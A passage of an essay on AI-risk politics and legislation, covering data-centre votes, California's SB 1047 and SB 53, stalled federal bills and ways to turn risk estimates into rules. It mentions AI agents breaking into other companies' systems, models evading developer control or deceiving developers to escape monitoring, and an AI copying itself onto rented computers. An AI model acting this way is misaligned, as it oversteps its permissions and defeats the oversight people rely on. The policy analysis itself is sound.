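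It seems most likely that local costs were the main cause and that unease about AI contributed. None of these polls asked about catastrophe. "Harm from AI" could mean lost jobs, fake videos or human extinction, and Steinhauser spoke of jobs and energy prices.

It is also unclear how many seats the issue decided. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", but Democrats did well in many races that year. The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after allowing for party, ideology and background. But while CBS found that 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

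### When the certain cost is on the other side

When a precaution has a certain cost, as in the levee example, voters' reluctance to accept a cost now for a benefit later usually favours people who would rather do nothing. The same reluctance can work against AI developers, because in these local votes the near and fairly sure costs came from building. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to set aside 546 acres for data centres. They were refusing noise, water use and perhaps higher bills, and they gave up mostly tax revenue and possible future benefits from AI.

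The cost was a forecast here too, and it could be wrong. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

Fear of losing votes can change politicians' positions before an election shows whether that fear is justified. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but announced a halt to new data centre permits during the campaign. He lost. In Wisconsin, David Crowley dropped his opposition to a moratorium under pressure from his opponent and won. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor that Data Center Watch tracked, 32 support tighter rules for data centres and 12 support bans or pauses.

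But an alliance between people who fear AI and people worried about their electricity bills may not last. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. A company that pays for its own power plant and saves water can satisfy many of its neighbours without making the system it trains there any less dangerous. A company that loses a vote in one town can also build in another.

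### Concern and votes

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of people said that AI was developing too fast, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so. In a July poll of likely voters, 84% named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their single most important issue (Emerson College Polling, *Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). The 64% and TrueDot's 3% can both be accurate, because someone can want AI to slow down and still choose a senator for other reasons.

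A politician would be wrong to ignore even the 3%. If 3% of Ohio's voters had switched from Brown to his opponent, his five-point win would have become a one-point defeat. But this matters only if those people would have switched, and many of the voters who care most about data centres may already have belonged to the party that opposed the centres. Pollsters could learn more by copying the experiment with the imaginary governors, this time describing a candidate who supports a safety-testing law for AI, saying what the law would cost, and seeing how many people change their vote.

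## What do legislators need before they impose a cost?

A politician who is sure that voters want safer AI still has to write a law, and an estimate of the probability of catastrophe gives her little help with that. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at over 10%. A senator who believes him still can't ban every model he considers too dangerous, because other researchers would give other estimates and a company couldn't find out in advance whether it was breaking the law.

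The town by the river has an easier task than legislators who are considering a law on AI. It can order residents to leave when the water reaches five metres. The council can defend the order with decades of flood records, anyone can read the gauge, and the price of a night in a shelter is known. A law on AI also needs a reason that its supporters can defend to people who disagree with them about how likely a catastrophe is, a trigger that someone can measure, and a cost that its supporters can state.

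The trigger is often the hardest part. SB 53, a 2025 California law, offers useful criteria for a good one. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officials who recommend changes to the law's coverage must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could check the result. A p(doom) meets none of these criteria. The number of computing operations used in training meets them fairly well, but it doesn't measure danger.

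### Too early or too late

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the legislator's problem the "evidence dilemma". A legislator who waits for strong evidence of a danger may get it too late to act, but if she acts on weak evidence, people will have paid for a law that may turn out to be useless or unnecessary.

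Acting early can mean acting wrongly, as when British officials correctly expected a pandemic but prepared for the wrong one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that influenza topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

Waiting is riskier than it looks because laws take time. California's legislators began work on SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic AI risk, in February 2024. That bill failed, and a weaker one, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The state will publish its first summary of the incidents companies report under SB 53 in 2027, about three years after the first bill. A legislator who plans to wait for a clear sign of danger has to allow for the time it will take to pass a law after that sign appears.

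### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. One reason given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is that future AI, without proper human control, "may also have the potential" to help people create weapons of mass destruction. The phrase expresses uncertainty twice, with "may" and "potential", but gives no probability.

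Wiener defined the harm more precisely than the risk. A "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting with little supervision in a way that would be a crime if committed by a person.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

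An early version of the bill set a stricter standard of proof. According to a California Senate analysis, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. It is very hard to prove that a general-purpose model can't do something, just as the engineers at Morton Thiokol couldn't prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. When there is little evidence, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. The later version required "reasonable care" instead, which would have left a court to decide how much risk was too much.

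Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm American innovation. She knew the field well, but she also had a commercial interest, since her AI start-up had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Before his decision, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the bill would have "a chilling effect on the industry" (TheWrap).

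Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the bill applied to an extremely small set of developers, and that many of them already ran similar tests. This reply weakens the claim of high benefits as well as the claim of high costs. If companies were already doing most of what the bill required, its main effect would have been to keep them from stopping later.

Some of the costs were easy to state. If an audit cost $2 million, for example, that would be at most 2% of the cost of training a covered model. The cost of legal uncertainty was much harder to estimate, because a company might not learn what counted as an unreasonable risk until someone sued it, and nobody can count the models that a worried company decides not to build.

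Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted any law to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

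Newsom's first objection correctly identifies a gap, but that gap is a better reason to cover some smaller models too than to exempt the large ones. His second objection suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan is easy to identify in advance, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon might use the same chatbot that other people use for homework. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but he didn't say what finding would satisfy him, so Wiener couldn't know what to bring him the following year.

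### What the second law left out

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. A comparison of the two texts shows which costs had gone:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
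| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
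| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Audits and shutdown were still under discussion a few months earlier. According to the California Assembly (2025), a July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow. It would also have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to be able to.

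In SB 53, legislators kept SB 1047's claims about risk almost unchanged but removed the measures that could have stopped a model's release. The legislature's findings still mention catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control". The definition of catastrophic risk even covers a model that evades its developer's control, which SB 1047 didn't mention in those words.

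SB 53 also kept the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Newsom had criticised. Because of the revenue limit, its strictest duties apply to fewer companies than the threshold alone would cover. The fact that the threshold survived suggests that what the law required of companies mattered more to its passage than which models it covered. SB 53 partly meets Newsom's demand for adaptability by requiring a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027.

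SB 53 is easier to defend to a sceptic than SB 1047 was, because accident reports cost little and are useful even if the risk of catastrophe is tiny. It also partly addresses the evidence dilemma, because the reports could supply some of the evidence that legislators lacked in 2024.

But the reports may omit the most informative events, the near misses that legislators would want to know about while there is still time to act. Losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion of property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without such harm, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone. A company might not have to report a similar break-in that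 did less than $1 billion of damage, unless the agents also deceived the company in that way.

SB 53 also lets each large developer set its own danger thresholds. The developer must follow the plan it publishes, but it can rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In September 2026 California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, a subject that SB 53 had largely left to the companies. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said it supported this law, according to The Indian Express. Newsom signed it after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the evidence had changed as well as the politics. Waiting for that evidence was tolerable because the accidents were small enough to survive.

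### Washington after the warnings

Newsom signed the auditing law in the same week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed and added his own figure, though it covered ten years and Coxon's deadline was about four years away. Neither statement included advice on what Congress should require.

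Politicians from both parties still responded within days. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. He was worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win the AI race, and said it was leading China by "a pretty good period".

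Trump's answer is also a warning about an uncertain loss, but he gave no probability for it and did not say how much a safety law would increase the danger. If America has a long lead, a short delay is less dangerous. A three-month test would use up at most a quarter of a one-year lead. Someone who agrees with Trump could fairly reply that nobody knows how long the lead is, and that several short delays would add up to a long one. Judging that reply requires an estimate of the delay, which neither side has provided.

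John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without "in any way harming" America's ability to stay ahead. This is hard to believe, because a law that never delayed a company or took up its staff's time would probably not make its models much safer.

Thune was negotiating a bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would create a "duty of care", requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let companies challenge that in court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring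 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. Reuters couldn't immediately find out what would count as "reasonable".

American courts can judge ordinary accidents by a version of the break-even rule. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand in effect held that someone is careless if he skips a precaution that was worth its cost. That test also needs a probability. If Congress imposes a duty of care, it therefore leaves the choice of probability to the companies, the commerce secretary and eventually a judge, none of whom has better evidence than Congress.

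On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold reported disagreements over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that his committee couldn't take up the bill before the election. In November, Cruz hoped for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

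The White House instead produced a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed in September. It relies largely on promises, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The companies could easily make these promises because they can stop keeping them at any time. In early December, AP still described the accord as voluntary.

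Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most expensive measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The House version, as The Standard describes it, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

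That makes the cost impossible to state in advance, because the pause could last six months or many years depending on how quickly the department hired people. The definition of superintelligence is another difficulty. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include being able to speed up AI research and to break into secured computer systems. Today's models can already do some of both, so much depends on how the criteria combine and how much of each ability is too much. Both versions of the bill went to committees, and neither has become law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

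Other proposals would restore provisions that California gave up. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June with support from both parties. It would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would still have to decide how likely and how near a catastrophe must be to count as imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

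Democrats will control both houses from January, but AP found no clear consensus among lawmakers on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Trump says existing powers are enough, and he can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. To pass a federal law, legislators therefore probably need either a cost that Trump will accept or a reason that persuades many Republicans to defy him.

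### Turning a probability into a rule

Legislators who can't agree on a probability can still write a rule in several ways. The simplest is a computing threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they know whether the rule applies. But as methods improve, the same abilities take less computing to produce. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today is over the threshold, but in two years a company could build its equal with 5 × 10²⁵, and the law wouldn't apply. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would postpone the problem by a little over three years, but it would also cover more models that are harmless today.

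Nuclear regulators set a tolerable level of risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for people living near a nuclear power station, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator had to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A rule like this makes explicit how much risk the public should bear and how much a company must spend to reduce it.

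In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If each forecast is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' figure is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is intolerable under the British rule, and the superforecasters' is about 1 in 20,000, which falls in the middle band. A regulator who believed the superforecasters could therefore let AI companies carry on, but would still have to make them pay for every precaution whose cost wasn't grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Most people would probably also want a stricter limit for a risk to everyone on Earth than for a risk to a power station's neighbours.

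The risk is hard to measure. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from records of pump and valve failures, but they have no comparable records for an AI that escapes control. Even reactor estimates can be too optimistic. American regulators aim for no more than one damaged core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect about two damaged cores, but there have been at least five. This is only weak evidence against the estimates, because a single tsunami led to three of the five, at Fukushima, and not every reactor had to meet the American standard.

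A national risk register ranks dangers by likelihood and impact so that a government can decide what to prepare for. Britain's assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Even the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration is above that probability threshold, since 0.12% by 2100 averages about 1 in 65,000 a year. The two-year limit is the bigger obstacle, because a government that uses it could leave out a danger until there was hardly time to prepare.

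Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking what abilities a government would need in many different emergencies, without first ranking the emergencies by likelihood. If an AI copied itself onto rented computers, for instance, who would notice, and who would have the legal power to switch the computers off? In a small trial, they rated 13 of 65 government abilities against a range of scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. They treat the ranking as tentative because the ratings came from their own team, with at most two for each ability. If the ranking holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on a probability. This would help them respond to a crisis, but would be less useful against a catastrophe that leaves no time to act.

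The last device is the if-then commitment, which imposes a cost only if a dangerous capability appears. For example, a law could say that if a model breaks into a test network, the company can't release it until outsiders have tested its safeguards. A company might set itself the same condition. A sceptic who is sure no model will do this should expect the law to cost little more than testing models for the capability, whereas a general pause would be expensive even if he is right.

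The law then depends on how models are tested. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A test can also miss an ability that appears only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to stop at 20, so the law has to specify how much testing is enough and who does it. The senators hadn't settled who would do the testing either, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes as the main fight over their bill.
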